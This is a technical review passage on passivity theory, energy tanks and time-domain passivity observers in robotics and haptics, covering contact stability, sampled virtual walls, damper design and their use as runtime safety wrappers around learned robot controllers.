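# Energy tanks and passivity observers as runtime wrappers for learned controllers

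## Energy, ports and passivity

Energy tanks and passivity observers are control software that tracks the energy a controller puts into a machine and intervenes when an energy allowance is used up. They come from robotics and from haptics, the engineering of devices through which a person feels a virtual or distant object. Both rely on passivity: a passive system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. More recently, researchers have used them as wrappers for learned controllers. A wrapper sits between the controller and the motors, where it monitors energy and may alter commands without access to the controller's internals. This is attractive because it offers a guarantee that does not depend on how the controller works. It is harder to establish whether that guarantee makes the machine safe to connect to people, objects and other automated controllers.

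Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, model a robot arm as two 10 kg masses joined by a spring, which represents the flex in every real arm. The motor pushes the first mass, and the second mass is the hand. A controller holds the first mass near a target position. It also measures the contact force at the hand and adds ten times that force to the motor's push. This is force feedback, a common way to make a heavy arm feel light. The arm settles in free air. But when the hand is attached to an external spring with a stiffness of 100 N/m, which is stable on its own, the arm swings a little under once per second, and the swings double in size roughly every 0.3 seconds. By the same equations, the arm stays stable only if the external spring is softer than about 11 N/m.

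In 1987 Eppinger and Seering, in *Introduction to Dynamic Models for Robot Force Control*, described instabilities in both of the force-controlled robots then in use at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. An unstable arm often hits the workpiece and bounces off repeatedly. They attributed the instability to flex between the motor and the force sensor. Their model of a rigid arm was stable at any force-feedback gain, but their model with one flexible joint was stable only up to a limit, which was a gain of 1.16 for typical industrial values and a very stiff workpiece. They added that slow sampling, friction and backlash can also cause instability. Colgate and Hogan (1989), in *An analysis of contact instability in terms of passive physical equivalents*, showed that no force-feedback controller can avoid such a limit when the motor and sensor are at different points on the arm.

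Testing an arm by itself reveals little about how it behaves in contact, and engineers cannot model in advance every object its hand might touch. Energy provides a property that they can establish for the arm alone and that remains useful after contact.

### Ports and stored energy

A power port is a pair of signals whose product is the power passing between two systems. At the arm's hand, the pair is force and velocity, and the power is $P = F^\top v$. In a circuit, the pair is voltage and current. By convention, power is positive when it flows into the system under study. In general notation, the system has an input $u$ and an output $y$ of the same dimension, and the power at the port is $y^\top u$.

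A storage function $V$ is a non-negative function of the system's state that plays the part of its stored energy. The system is passive if some such function satisfies, for every possible input and every later time $t$,

$$V(t) - V(0) \le \int_0^t y^\top(s)\,u(s)\,ds.$$

The left side is the change in stored energy since the start, and the right side is the net energy that has come in through the port. Stored energy can therefore grow by no more than what came in, and any shortfall has gone to friction or heat. Because $V$ cannot drop below zero, the net energy anyone can take out is at most $V(0)$, the energy stored at the start. In his MIT lecture slides *Interaction Stability*, Hogan compares this to a bank account that accepts any deposit but has no overdraft.

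Three components show the range of cases.

- A spring of stiffness $k$, stretched by $x$, stores $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. That energy changes at the rate $kx\,v$, which is exactly force times velocity, so the inequality holds with an equals sign. Engineers call such a system lossless. It returns everything it receives.
- A damper resists motion with a force $bv$ and so takes in power $bv^2$, which is never negative. It stores nothing, $V = 0$ satisfies the inequality, and the damper is passive without being lossless.
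- A motor drive can push with 10 N in the direction of travel for as long as the travel lasts. At half a metre per second that is 5 watts, or 18,000 joules in an hour, and the next hour brings another 18,000. No finite $V(0)$ covers this. The drive is active: it can supply net energy from its own source, in this case the mains.

*Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) proves that a system is passive if and only if the maximum energy that can be extracted from it is finite for every starting state. That maximum is a valid storage function, usually one of many. The storage function $V$ therefore need not be a physical energy, and for software it is a bookkeeping quantity that the designer is free to choose.

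The shaking arm fails this test at the hand. Hogan and Buerger calculate that when something pushes and pulls the hand at any frequency between about 2 and 10 radians per second, the arm gives out more energy over each cycle than it takes in. The arm oscillates against the spring at between 5 and 6 radians per second, which is inside that band. The spring returns all the energy it receives, while the arm adds energy from its motor on every swing.

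### The arm's two ports

That last point holds for arms in general, and the equation of motion shows why. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, start from the standard model of an arm with joint angles $q$:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q = \tau - \nabla U(q) - D(q)\,\dot q - C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q.$$

Here $M$ is the inertia, $C$ collects the centrifugal and Coriolis terms, $D$ is friction, $U$ is the potential energy of gravity and any physical springs, $\nabla U$ is its gradient with respect to the joint angles, and $\tau$ is the total torque at the joints. The mechanical energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot q^\top M \dot q + U$. To find how fast it changes, differentiate it and substitute for $\ddot q$ from the equation of motion. The potential terms cancel. The Coriolis terms cancel against the change in $M$, since those forces do no work.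 What remains is

$$\dot E = \dot q^\top \tau - \dot q^\top D(q)\,\dot q.$$

Torque reaches the joints from two places. The motors apply $\tau_c$. Contact at the hand applies a force $F$, which the arm's geometry converts into joint torques $J^\top(q)F$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that turns joint velocities into hand velocity, $\dot x = J\dot q$. With $\tau = \tau_c + J^\top F$, the power balance becomes

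$$\dot E = \tau_c^\top \dot q \;+\; F^\top \dot x \;-\; \dot q^\top D(q)\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the power entering at the motor port, the second is the power entering at the contact port, and the third is the friction loss, which is never negative. Without friction, the arm would be lossless.

With the motors off, the first term vanishes and the arm is passive at the hand. Any energy beyond what the arm already stored or received through contact has to enter at the motor port. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) concludes that, because the robot's body is passive by physics, the quantity to observe and bound is the energy that the controller injects at the pair $(\tau_c, \dot q)$. This is convenient because the robot's computer normally already has both signals, the motor command and the joint motion.

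### Controllers that imitate springs and dampers

One way to keep the motor port passive is to choose a controller that behaves like a passive object. Impedance control does this by making the robot respond to contact like a chosen spring and damper. Hogan set out the approach in *Impedance Control* (1985). He argued that controlling position alone or force alone is not enough for a robot that handles objects, since both depend on the object as much as on the robot. The relation between force and motion at the hand, however, is a property of the robot that a designer can specify.

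In the simplest version the motors produce the torques that a real spring of stiffness $K$ and a real damper $B$ would produce if they joined the hand to a fixed point $x_0$:

$$\tau_c = J^\top\big(K(x_0 - x) - B\dot x\big).$$

Take as storage function the arm's mechanical energy plus the energy of the imaginary spring, $V = E + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top K (x-x_0)$. When one differentiates it, the spring's share of the motor power cancels against the change in the spring's energy, which leaves

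$$\dot V = F^\top\dot x - \dot x^\top B\,\dot x - \dot q^\top D\,\dot q \;\le\; F^\top \dot x.$$

This is the passivity inequality at the contact port in its rate form. It does not depend on the masses, the friction or the size of the gains, as long as $K$ and $B$ are those of a physically possible spring and damper. Hogan and Buerger note that it holds even if contact happens at the elbow. Hogan's lecture extends the local stability result to a controller with wrong measurements of the arm's geometry, provided that the errors are consistent with one another. The theory of connected systems then implies that the arm will not become unstable in contact with any passive object.

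The proof holds only if $x_0$ and $K$ are fixed. Whatever moves $x_0$ does work on the spring, and raising $K$ while the spring is stretched adds stored energy that the arm's motion did not supply. Hogan and Buerger add that passivity can also fail in practice because a digital controller acts in steps and always slightly late, and because real arms have dynamics between motor and sensor that the model leaves out. With force feedback, the controller no longer imitates a physical system. For an arm with one flexible mode and a feedback gain above 1, the equivalent mechanical system has negative mass and negative stiffness, which no physical parts have. The shaking arm had a gain of 10, well above that threshold.

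### Neural policies

A policy is a trained function that maps observations to commands. Here it is a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, and often has millions of weights. Reinforcement learning sets these weights by trial and error. At each time step $k$, the policy receives a state $s_k$ and issues an action $a_k$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward $r_k$. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For a robot, the action may be the joint torques, or a position or velocity target that a conventional inner controller turns into torques. Other robot policies learn from human demonstrations. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) lists Diffusion Policy, which generates movements from camera images, and ACT, which outputs actions in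 chunks, among current examples. *PaCo-VLA* itself is built around vision-language-action models, which also take written instructions as input.

A spring's force comes from a potential, so the spring does zero net work on a hand that moves around any closed path. Nothing in the training procedure enforces this condition on a network that maps hand position to force. If the network's force does 0.2 joules of net work around some loop, a thousand laps yield 200 joules, and the total grows without limit as the laps continue. Such a controller is active by van der Schaft's criterion, even if each individual command looks sensible. Adding an inner spring-and-damper loop does not make the controller passive, because the policy then moves the spring's anchor point at every step, and moving the anchor does work.

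A particular policy might still be passive on a particular arm. Proving this from the weights would require finding a storage function and showing that the inequality holds for every state and input with the network in the loop. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for a family of properties that includes passivity. They train the controller and a storage function together, search for states that violate the inequality, train again on those states, and finally run a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on the relevant functions over whole boxes of states. In two numerical examples, the method certified regions up to 78 times larger than those certified by a matrix-inequality test they derived for comparison. The method can also check a controller whose weights are already fixed,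 but it needs equations for the system under control, and the certificate covers only a bounded set of states and disturbances.

The other obstacle is network size. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) explains that layer-by-layer certificates lead to matrix problems that grow with the total number of neurons. An alternative that needs less computation replaces the whole network with a single bound on how fast its output can change with its input, but this discards so much information that a stable system may fail the test. The paper's method is a compromise between the two, with a final test whose size depends on the last two layers and not on depth. It assumes a linear model of the machine with a bounded allowance for modelling error, whereas the arm's equation above is nonlinear. With these advances, a proof may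 well become feasible for a small policy that reads only joint angles. For a policy that reads camera images, a proof from the weights would also need a model of everything in the room, since the image depends on it.

A wrapper avoids the proof by checking energy while the policy runs. It can compute the integral of $\tau_c^\top\dot q$ over the run so far from two measured signals, without access to the policy's weights. A passivity observer tracks this integral and triggers damping when it shows a net energy output, while an energy tank holds a finite virtual store from which every command must draw. With either method, the controller no longer has to satisfy the inequality for all inputs, but the wrapper must detect an impending violation during the run and alter the command in time. Zanella and colleagues consider it a main advantage of the tank that the controller need not resemble any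 physical object. The shield in *PaCo-VLA* applies the same checks to every proposed command, whether it comes from a trained network or a random number generator.

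## Why a controller that meets unknown systems is asked to be passive

A wrapper could enforce a speed limit or a maximum force instead of an energy inequality. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) call the argument for passivity "passivity as must" in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. A robot will touch things that are passive but whose dynamics nobody has modelled. Passive systems joined by a link that creates no energy are passive as a whole, so a passive robot cannot set off runaway motion in any of these things. A converse result shows that for any robot that is not passive, there is some passive system that would make the pair unstable.

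### Partners without a model

Force feedback made the shaking arm unstable, but ordinary position control can also cause instability. Hogan and Buerger consider an arm of mass $m$ with friction $b$, whose motor pushes in proportion to the position error (gain $K_P$) and to the accumulated error (gain $K_I$). The arm alone is stable if $K_I < bK_P/m$. When it grips an object of mass $m_e$, the limit falls to $bK_P/(m+m_e)$. Even if a designer cautiously sets $K_I$ to half the original limit, the arm becomes unstable once the object has more mass than the arm. Most robots are much heavier than their payloads, so the problem usually doesn't appear, but a robot in space or under water may handle very large masses.

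Hogan and Buerger explain why two of control theory's standard ways to handle unknown influences fit contact badly. One treats contact as a disturbance of limited size that does not depend on what the robot does, but a rigid wall pushes back as hard as the robot pushes. The other treats contact as an error in the robot's model. Such methods usually assume that the unmodelled dynamics lie outside the frequency range of interest, but two people shaking hands move at similar speeds and with similar forces. The robot also cannot simply identify the object first, because the easiest way to identify it is to touch it, which already requires a stable controller. Califano and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that the environment is linear.

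Assuming that a system is passive requires much less knowledge of it. Any assembly of masses, springs, dampers and rigid constraints is passive, whatever their parameter values and even if the parts are nonlinear. In *Converse passivity theorems*, Khong and van der Schaft (2017) call it "not completely unreasonable" to assume a passive environment, since robot and environment interact through force and velocity.

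### Joining two passive systems

Let the robot have storage function $V_r$ and the object $V_e$. While the hand holds the object, both move at the same velocity $v$, and the forces between them are equal and opposite. If the object pushes on the robot with force $F$, the robot pushes on the object with $-F$. Passivity of each gives

$$V_r(t)-V_r(0)\le\int_0^t F^\top v\,ds,\qquad V_e(t)-V_e(0)\le-\int_0^t F^\top v\,ds.$$

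The two integrals cancel when added, which leaves

$$V_r(t)+V_e(t)\;\le\;V_r(0)+V_e(0).$$

If the robot starts with 3 joules and the object with 2, their total never exceeds 5. Since neither storage function can be negative, neither system can hold more than 5 joules. The proof uses no masses, stiffnesses or equations of motion. If something else pushes on the shared point with force $e$, the right side gains the term $\int e^\top v\,ds$. The pair is then passive at that new port, so the same proof applies when a third passive system is connected there, then a fourth, and so on.

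The cancellation depends on how the systems are linked. Hogan points out that if one system's output feeds the next system's input with no reaction in the other direction, power is not conserved and the theorem does not apply. Hogan and Buerger note that a pair in contact may not settle at its equilibrium if the act of coupling stores energy or the contact slides with friction, although the pair's energy remains bounded.

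### The converse

The theorem shows that passivity is enough. The word "must" requires the converse, and three proofs of it cover different kinds of robot.

Colgate and Hogan proved in 1988 that a linear robot with one input and one output stays stable when joined to any passive system if and only if the robot is itself passive. Their argument concerns the timing of force and velocity. When a smoothly oscillating force acts on a linear system, the system's velocity oscillates at the same frequency, shifted by some part of a cycle. For a passive system the shift is at most a quarter cycle, or 90 degrees, in either direction. An ideal spring shifts by 90 degrees one way and an ideal mass by 90 degrees the other. Two joined systems can amplify an oscillation only if their shifts add up to more than 180 degrees, and the shifts of two passive systems never do. A robot that is not passive exceeds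 90 degrees at some frequency. Joining it to a pure spring or a pure mass can then take the total past 180 degrees, and with the right stiffness or mass the oscillation grows.

So a linear robot that stays stable with every possible spring and every possible mass is passive. The shaking arm fails this test only with springs. In Hogan and Buerger's model, such an arm stayed stable with every mass they attached, from 0.1 to 10 kg.

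Stramigioli's 2015 proof covers nonlinear systems. For any robot that is not passive and any number $K$, the proof constructs a passive partner that draws more than $K$ joules out of the robot, so that the partner's state grows beyond $K$. The partner may differ for each $K$, so Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, describe the result as demonstrating "some sort of instability".

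Their own theorem uses a stricter idea of stability. They measure a signal by the integral of its square and call the joined system stable if the response is never larger than some fixed multiple $\gamma$ of the disturbance. They prove that a single $\gamma$ can serve for all bounded passive partners if and only if the robot is output strictly passive. This means that the robot dissipates at least a fixed multiple of its squared output, as a real damper does when the output is velocity:

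$$\int_0^T u^\top y\,dt\;\ge\;\varepsilon\int_0^T |y|^2\,dt,\qquad \varepsilon>0.$$

They illustrate the condition with a mass on a spring that obeys $m\dot v=-dv+F$. With $d>0$ the oscillation dies out. With $d=0$ the mass is still passive, but on a frictionless spring it oscillates forever, and small pushes in time with the motion make the oscillation grow without limit. With $d<0$ the oscillation grows by itself. A spring with enough drag can steady a mass whose $d$ is slightly negative, but only a positive $d$ is safe with every spring. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) shows that plain passivity is exactly the right condition if every partner is output strictly passive and each pair may have its own $\gamma$.

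The Khong–van der Schaft theorem applies to a bounded robot that is the sum of a linear time-invariant part and a linear passive part. Their earlier *Converse passivity theorems* stated the result for any bounded time-invariant system. The later restriction matters because the proof requires the possible signals to form a vector space, meaning that the sum of two possible histories is also possible, and nonlinear robots generally violate this. An arm with a neural policy is nonlinear, so the claim that passivity is necessary for it rests on Stramigioli's weaker form of instability. The forward theorem does not require the robot to be linear.

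### Bounded energy and success at a task

The robot and a passive partner therefore cannot generate an unbounded amount of energy together. Zanella and colleagues call this property contact stability, and it rules out the growing oscillation of the shaking arm.

Passivity does not imply that the motion settles. Hogan warns in his lecture that passivity is not the same as stability. A puck gliding on frictionless ice, for example, is passive but never stops. Proving that a system stays near a resting point also requires its storage function to have a minimum there. Proving that it comes to rest requires friction or damping that keeps removing energy until the motion stops.

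A system that comes to rest may still stop in the wrong place. An arm under impedance control that presses against a wall stops short of its target, where the wall's force balances the imaginary spring. A robot with its motors switched off also satisfies the passivity inequality, but it performs no task. Whether the robot inserts the peg or wipes the table depends on the policy, and the theorem does not guarantee either.

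### People as passive partners

Muscles convert chemical energy into work, so a person can supply net energy for a long time. Engineers still usually model the user as passive. *Stability of Haptic Displays* gives the usual reasons: people remain stable when they handle ordinary passive objects, and the assumption is most plausible at frequencies too high for voluntary movement. The first reason informally applies the converse theorem to the person instead of the robot. But the theorem requires stability with all passive objects, and everyday experience covers only some of them.

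Measurements only partly support the assumption that a human operator is passive. Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli found in *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator* that a relaxed arm is strictly passive, meaning it dissipates energy, but voluntary arm motions are partly non-passive.

*Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (Black and Salcudean, 2025) reports more recent results that at first seem more favourable. It studied a system for remote ultrasound examinations in which a distant expert moves a virtual probe, and a novice who sees it through a mixed-reality headset keeps a real probe aligned with it. In the experiment, a computer generated the virtual probe's path, and twelve people each followed it for six minutes, at frequencies up to about 0.63 Hz. Black and Salcudean fitted a mass-spring-damper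 model to each person's tracking and reported "a large excess of passivity". The fitted models remained passive up to about 4.6 Hz.

That limit is an extrapolation to seven times the highest frequency in the test, as Black and Salcudean acknowledge. For their main energy measure, they multiplied the virtual probe's position and velocity by those of the real probe and summed the products over time, rather than using physical power at the hand. When someone tracks well, the two sets of numbers nearly agree, so each product is close to a square and the sum rises. The measure therefore largely confirms good tracking. A second version that included force also stayed positive. The analysis assumes a person who is able, attentive and committed to following the probe, which is reasonable for an ultrasound assistant but excludes someone who is startled or pulls away. The results help a designer of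 that teleoperation system, but they do not establish that a person holding a robot's hand is passive at the contact port.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultimate Passivity*, do not assume that people are passive, because this is not always true. They assume only that the energy at the person's port changes by a limited amount in each sampling period. Other environments can also be active, and Black and Salcudean give the example of surgery inside a beating heart. Passivity is even harder to justify as an assumption about other automated machines, because they have their own motors and controllers.

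Part of the guarantee still holds when the partner is active. The robot's inequality does not depend on the partner, so the energy the robot can deliver is still limited. But the person can keep adding energy, so the theorem no longer limits the total.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that passivity protects against partners the robot may never meet. The converse proves only that some dangerous passive partner exists. If the shaking arm's job were to carry loads of up to 10 kg in free space, the stiff spring that destabilises it would be irrelevant. Hogan, who helped to found the passivity approach, makes a related criticism in *Relaxing passivity for human-robot interaction* (Buerger and Hogan, 2007), which considers robots that exert large forces on people. Available motors are too heavy for the force they produce, so controllers try to mask the machine's own dynamics, which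 threatens stability. Buerger and Hogan argue that enforcing passivity often limits such machines to unacceptable performance, and they designed a controller that uses limited knowledge of human dynamics to improve performance.

Such alternatives again require a model of the partner, which Guo and colleagues observe offsets the ease of use that made passivity attractive. Their own relaxation lets the measured energy fall below zero by a limited amount, as long as it eventually returns to a non-negative level. The interconnection theorem then no longer holds. Two systems that satisfy the relaxed condition separately may violate it when joined, so a designer has to analyse each combination afresh. As a hardware option, Hogan and Buerger describe mounting a real spring and mass between the arm and whatever it touches. With suitable values, the arm never meets a load outside its stable range,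 though it may position objects less accurately.

The objection is weaker for an opaque neural policy. A designer can calculate which springs destabilise a linear arm and keep the arm away from them. A large nonlinear network usually allows no comparable calculation, so the designer does not know which systems to keep it away from.

Some tasks also need a continuous supply of energy. Califano and colleagues give the example of periodic locomotion, which a purely passive design cannot achieve. Wiping a table is another example. If the cloth meets 10 N of friction and the robot starts with 50 J, it can wipe at most 5 metres before the energy runs out.

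Califano and colleagues propose a supervisor, a higher-level program that grants the controller more energy as the task requires. Between grants, the robot satisfies the passivity inequality. Over the whole run, the total energy of the robot and a passive partner cannot exceed the initial amount plus everything granted. The protection depends on the rule for granting energy, because a supervisor that grants energy without limit removes the bound.

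Damping offers some protection against a partner that is itself active. Suppose the robot dissipates power $b|v|^2$ at the hand and the partner generates power $a(t)$. Adding the two energy balances as before gives

$$\dot V_r+\dot V_e\;\le\;a(t)-b|v|^2.$$

The total energy cannot grow while the robot dissipates at least as much as the partner generates. Zanella and colleagues call this robust stability, and the robot's dissipation is its passivity margin. With damping $b=20$ N·s/m, a hand moving at 0.3 m/s dissipates 1.8 watts, which is enough to offset a partner that generates 1 watt. At 0.1 m/s it dissipates only 0.2 watts, so the same partner adds energy faster than the damper removes it. A designer who relies on the margin therefore needs to estimate how much power the partner can generate at each speed.

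## Measuring energy at a port and damping the excess

A designer who relies on damping needs to know how much energy the damping must absorb. Some of that energy comes from the robot's own control software, which reads sensors and updates motors in steps and so generates energy even when it simulates a passive object.

### The sampled virtual wall

A virtual wall is a spring simulated in software. A person moves the handle of a haptic device, and the computer reads the handle's position every $T$ seconds. When the handle is at depth $x$ inside the wall, the motors push back with a force $Kx$. Unlike a real spring, the virtual one returns more energy than it received, because the motors hold each force until the next reading.

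Suppose the handle enters the wall at a steady speed $v$, reaches depth $d$ and leaves at the same speed. It moves by $vT$ between readings, so the force at any moment belongs to a position that is out of date by $vT/2$ on average. On the way in, the wall pushes back too weakly, by $KvT/2$ on average. On the way out, it pushes too strongly by the same amount. Each error acts over the distance $d$, so the person gets back more energy than they put in:

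$$E_{\text{gen}}\;\approx\;\tfrac12 KvT\,d+\tfrac12 KvT\,d\;=\;KTvd.$$

For a wall stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a sampling period of 1 ms, a speed of 0.1 m/s and a depth of 5 mm, the surplus is 5 millijoules (mJ). That is only 4% of the 125 mJ the wall stores at that depth, but a handle that bounces on the wall can pick up more energy at every contact.

Friction in the device can absorb this energy. A damper $b$ resists with a force $bv$ over the whole path of length $2d$ and so removes $2bvd$. That equals $KTvd$ when

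$$b=\frac{KT}{2},$$

which is 5 N·s/m for this wall. Speed and depth both cancel, so the same damping is enough for a fast press or a slow one.

Colgate and Schenkel derived the exact condition for linear virtual environments in 1994. Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound for a Class of Sampled-Data Systems*, repaired a gap in the original proof and found a simpler form of the bound. Let $H(z)$ be the linear rule that turns sampled positions into forces. In the 1994 form, the device is passive if and only if its physical damping satisfies

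$$b\;>\;\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Re}\{(1-e^{-j\omega T})\,H(e^{j\omega T})\}}{1-\cos\omega T}$$

at every frequency $\omega$ up to half the sampling rate. For a plain spring, $H=K$ and the real part is $K(1-\cos\omega T)$, so the condition becomes $b>KT/2$, the same value as the energy estimate. If the designer adds a virtual damper $B$ that works from the last two positions, the formula gives $KT/2+B$. More virtual damping thus requires more physical damping. In the fastest vibrations that the computer can register, the virtual damping force comes one step late and pushes with the motion.

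The model leaves out sensor noise and amplifier dynamics. The original result also assumed a passive operator, but Roberts and colleagues show that a slight change to the bound allows for a somewhat non-passive operator.

A fixed damper must be sized for the worst case, and it acts all the time. At the same sampling rate, a wall with a stiffness of 90,000 N/m needs 45 N·s/m of damping, which would resist the hand with a force of 9 N at 0.2 m/s even in free air. The formula also requires a linear $H$, and a neural policy is not linear.

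### The observer and the damper

Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, introduced a damper that acts only when the controller has generated energy. Their passivity observer adds up the energy at the port,

$$E(n)=T\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(k)\,v(k),$$

where a positive force resists the motion. If $E(n)$ is positive, the controller has absorbed net energy from the hand. If it is negative, the controller has generated $-E(n)$ joules, and the passivity controller, an adjustable damper, absorbs exactly that amount.

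Neither measuring the energy at a port nor damping the excess requires a model of the controller. The patent *Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Interfaces* (Hannaford and Ryu, 2006) shows that when many blocks are connected behind one open port, the energies at their internal connections cancel, so the energy summed at the open port is the total for everything behind it.

Most haptic devices measure motion and produce force. For these, the damper goes in series with the controller and changes the force. Each cycle has five steps.

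1. Read the velocity $v(n)$.
2. Get the commanded force $f_c(n)$ from the virtual wall or other controller.
3. Update the account: $E(n)=E(n-1)+T\big[f_c(n)v(n)+\alpha(n-1)v(n-1)^2\big]$. The last term is the energy that the damper absorbed in the previous cycle.
4. Set the damping to $\alpha(n)=-E(n)/\big(T\,v(n)^2\big)$ if $E(n)$ is negative, and to zero otherwise.
5. Send $f(n)=f_c(n)+\alpha(n)v(n)$ to the motors.

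After step 5, the net energy that has entered at the outer port is $E(n)+T\alpha(n)v(n)^2$. This equals $E(n)$ when $E(n)$ is not negative and zero when $E(n)$ is negative, so it never falls below zero, which proves passivity. The proof assumes that force and velocity stay constant within each cycle.

Heavy, highly geared machines often work the other way round: they measure force and produce motion. There the damper goes in parallel and changes the velocity. The software computes a commanded velocity $v_c(n)$ from the measured force $f(n)$ and then applies

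$$E(n)=E(n-1)+T\Big[f(n)v_c(n)+\frac{f(n-1)^2}{\alpha(n-1)}\Big],\qquad v(n)=v_c(n)+\frac{f(n)}{\alpha(n)},$$

with $1/\alpha(n)=-E(n)/\big(T f(n)^2\big)$ when the account is negative and $1/\alpha(n)=0$ otherwise.

The method cannot distinguish useful work from the start of an oscillation. Suppose a policy pushes a load with 10 N at 0.5 m/s while the account is at zero. Each millisecond creates a deficit of 5 mJ, and the damper applies 10 N in the opposite direction, which cancels the push. An energy tank starts with a stock of energy for such work and limits the command only when the stock runs low.

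### Why low speed causes trouble

The damper's force is $\alpha v=-E/(Tv)$, so it grows as the handle slows down. With a deficit of 2 mJ and a period of 1 ms, the formula gives a damping of 200 N·s/m and a force of 20 N at 0.1 m/s. At 0.01 m/s, it gives 20,000 N·s/m and 200 N, which is the peak force of the large device that Hannaford and Ryu used. Many smaller devices would saturate at much lower forces.

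A motor strong enough to produce 200 N would make matters worse, because it holds the force for the whole millisecond. If the handle moves like a free mass of 1 kg at 0.1 m/s, the 20 N force slows it to 0.08 m/s and removes 1.8 mJ, close to the target. If the same mass moves at 0.01 m/s, the 200 N force reverses its direction and leaves it moving at 0.19 m/s, which raises its kinetic energy from 0.05 mJ to 18 mJ. The damper then has to push the other way in the next cycle. Engineers call such rapid reversals chatter. A sampled damper takes energy out of a free mass $m$ only while $\alpha<2m/T$, or 2,000 N·s/m in this example.

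Limited sensor resolution adds to the problem. The position sensor in Hannaford and Ryu's device had steps of 0.008 mm, so at 1,000 readings per second the velocity estimate moved in steps of 8 mm/s. At a true speed of 10 mm/s, the estimate alternates between 8 and 16 mm/s, and the force needed to offset a 2 mJ deficit in one sample jumps between 250 and 125 N.

Hannaford and Ryu recommend capping the damper's force or $\alpha$ and carrying any unabsorbed energy over to the next cycle. With a cap of 20 N, the damper can remove 0.2 mJ per 1 ms cycle from a handle moving at 0.01 m/s, so a 2 mJ deficit takes 10 ms to clear, during which the passivity inequality fails. If the controller keeps generating more than 0.2 W at that speed, the deficit grows and the inequality does not bound it. With real motors, the wrapper's guarantee therefore holds only as long as the damper stays below the cap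 often enough to clear the deficit.

### Tests on haptic devices

Hannaford and Ryu tested the method on Excalibur, a three-axis device at the University of Washington that can push with up to 200 N. The user hit virtual Lego blocks, which had a stiffness of 90,000 N/m, at about 0.2 m/s, and the computer ran at 1,000 Hz. Without the damper, the handle kept bouncing. The first bounce was passive, but the smaller ones that followed generated energy. With the damper on, contact settled after about six bounces, and the damper's force stayed below 40 N. Capping that force at 20 N gave almost the same result, with slightly longer pulses.

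In a harder test, the inventors simulated a slow computer by updating the wall's force only every 15 ms, though they reduced its stiffness to 30,000 N/m. By the $KT/2$ rule, such a wall needs at least 225 N·s/m of fixed damping, before any allowance for the added delay. Without the damper, the device produced force pulses of up to 200 N. With it, contact settled within one bounce, though the damper's output then resembled noise as the contact force died away. In a simulation with the same stiffness and update rate, the damper needed about 350 N on the first bounce, more than Excalibur can produce.

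Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002), in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, repeated the 90,000 N/m test and added others in two Korean laboratories. Contact settled after about 13 bounces, compared with six before, so the bounce counts are only a rough guide. At Korea University, the team let a two-joint arm fall onto a virtual wall of 45,000 N/m with nobody holding it. The arm bounced about 10 mm and kept oscillating without the damper, but its largest bounce was 2 mm when the damper was on.

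In the falling-arm test, the method worked both with a single energy total for the hand's motion and with a separate observer and damper at each joint. Separate totals are stricter because energy absorbed at one joint cannot offset energy generated at the other.

These tests covered stiff walls, slow updates and an unattended arm. The controllers were all springs, simple simulations or conventional compensation routines, not learned policies.

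### Energy credit that delays the damper

In the repeated test, Excalibur's damper did not start until eight bounces had passed, although only the first bounce was passive. The observer's running total included the energy absorbed in that first bounce, so the total did not turn negative until the controller had put out more energy than that.

Credit can grow much larger than this. A user who works a virtual object with heavy damping might build up 3 joules. If they then press the sampled wall from the start of this section, which generates 5 mJ per press, the damper will not act for 600 presses. The passivity inequality holds throughout, since the wall returns energy that the user put in. Hannaford and Ryu point out that the credit limits the total, but the resulting activity may still be more than a designer wants. With any wrapper that enforces only the integral, a policy that has absorbed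 energy over a long period can release all of it in one violent movement.

One fix is to reset the running energy total to zero between contacts. Hannaford and colleagues reset it whenever the force stayed below a threshold for a set time, which they took as a sign of free motion. A threshold of 0.2 N and a time of 10 ms worked best. Contact then settled in about eight bounces instead of 13, and the damper started about 200 ms earlier. With a far smaller threshold, the damper ran all the time and free motion felt viscous. With a threshold of 20 N, a time of 100 ms produced no resets, while 1 ms produced too many. The team warns that the rule may not suit every virtual environment.

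Resetting the energy account is safe for passivity when it discards credit, because the damper then acts sooner, but not when it discards a deficit. If a capped damper has left the account negative, the reset erases the record of excess energy that the damper has not yet dissipated. Repeated resets of this kind would remove any limit on the total net energy the controller can supply.

Alternatively, the observer can continuously drop old energy from its sum. *Characterization of Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates* (2021) describes a teleoperation system in which a person controls a remote robot and feels contact forces estimated by a neural network. Its observer sums energy over only the last 10 samples (10 ms), so it reacts quickly to generated energy. The designers also capped the damping at 250 N·s/m.

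Such a short window gives false alarms. When the hand releases a passive spring of 1,000 N/m from a depth of 5 mm at 0.1 m/s, the spring returns about 4.5 mJ in the first 10 ms. If the energy it absorbed during compression has already left the window, the observer registers a deficit even though the spring is passive.

Ware, Ye and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, avoid the sum altogether and monitor power. Their observer computes

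$$P(n)=f(n)v(n)-\frac{dE_s}{dt},$$

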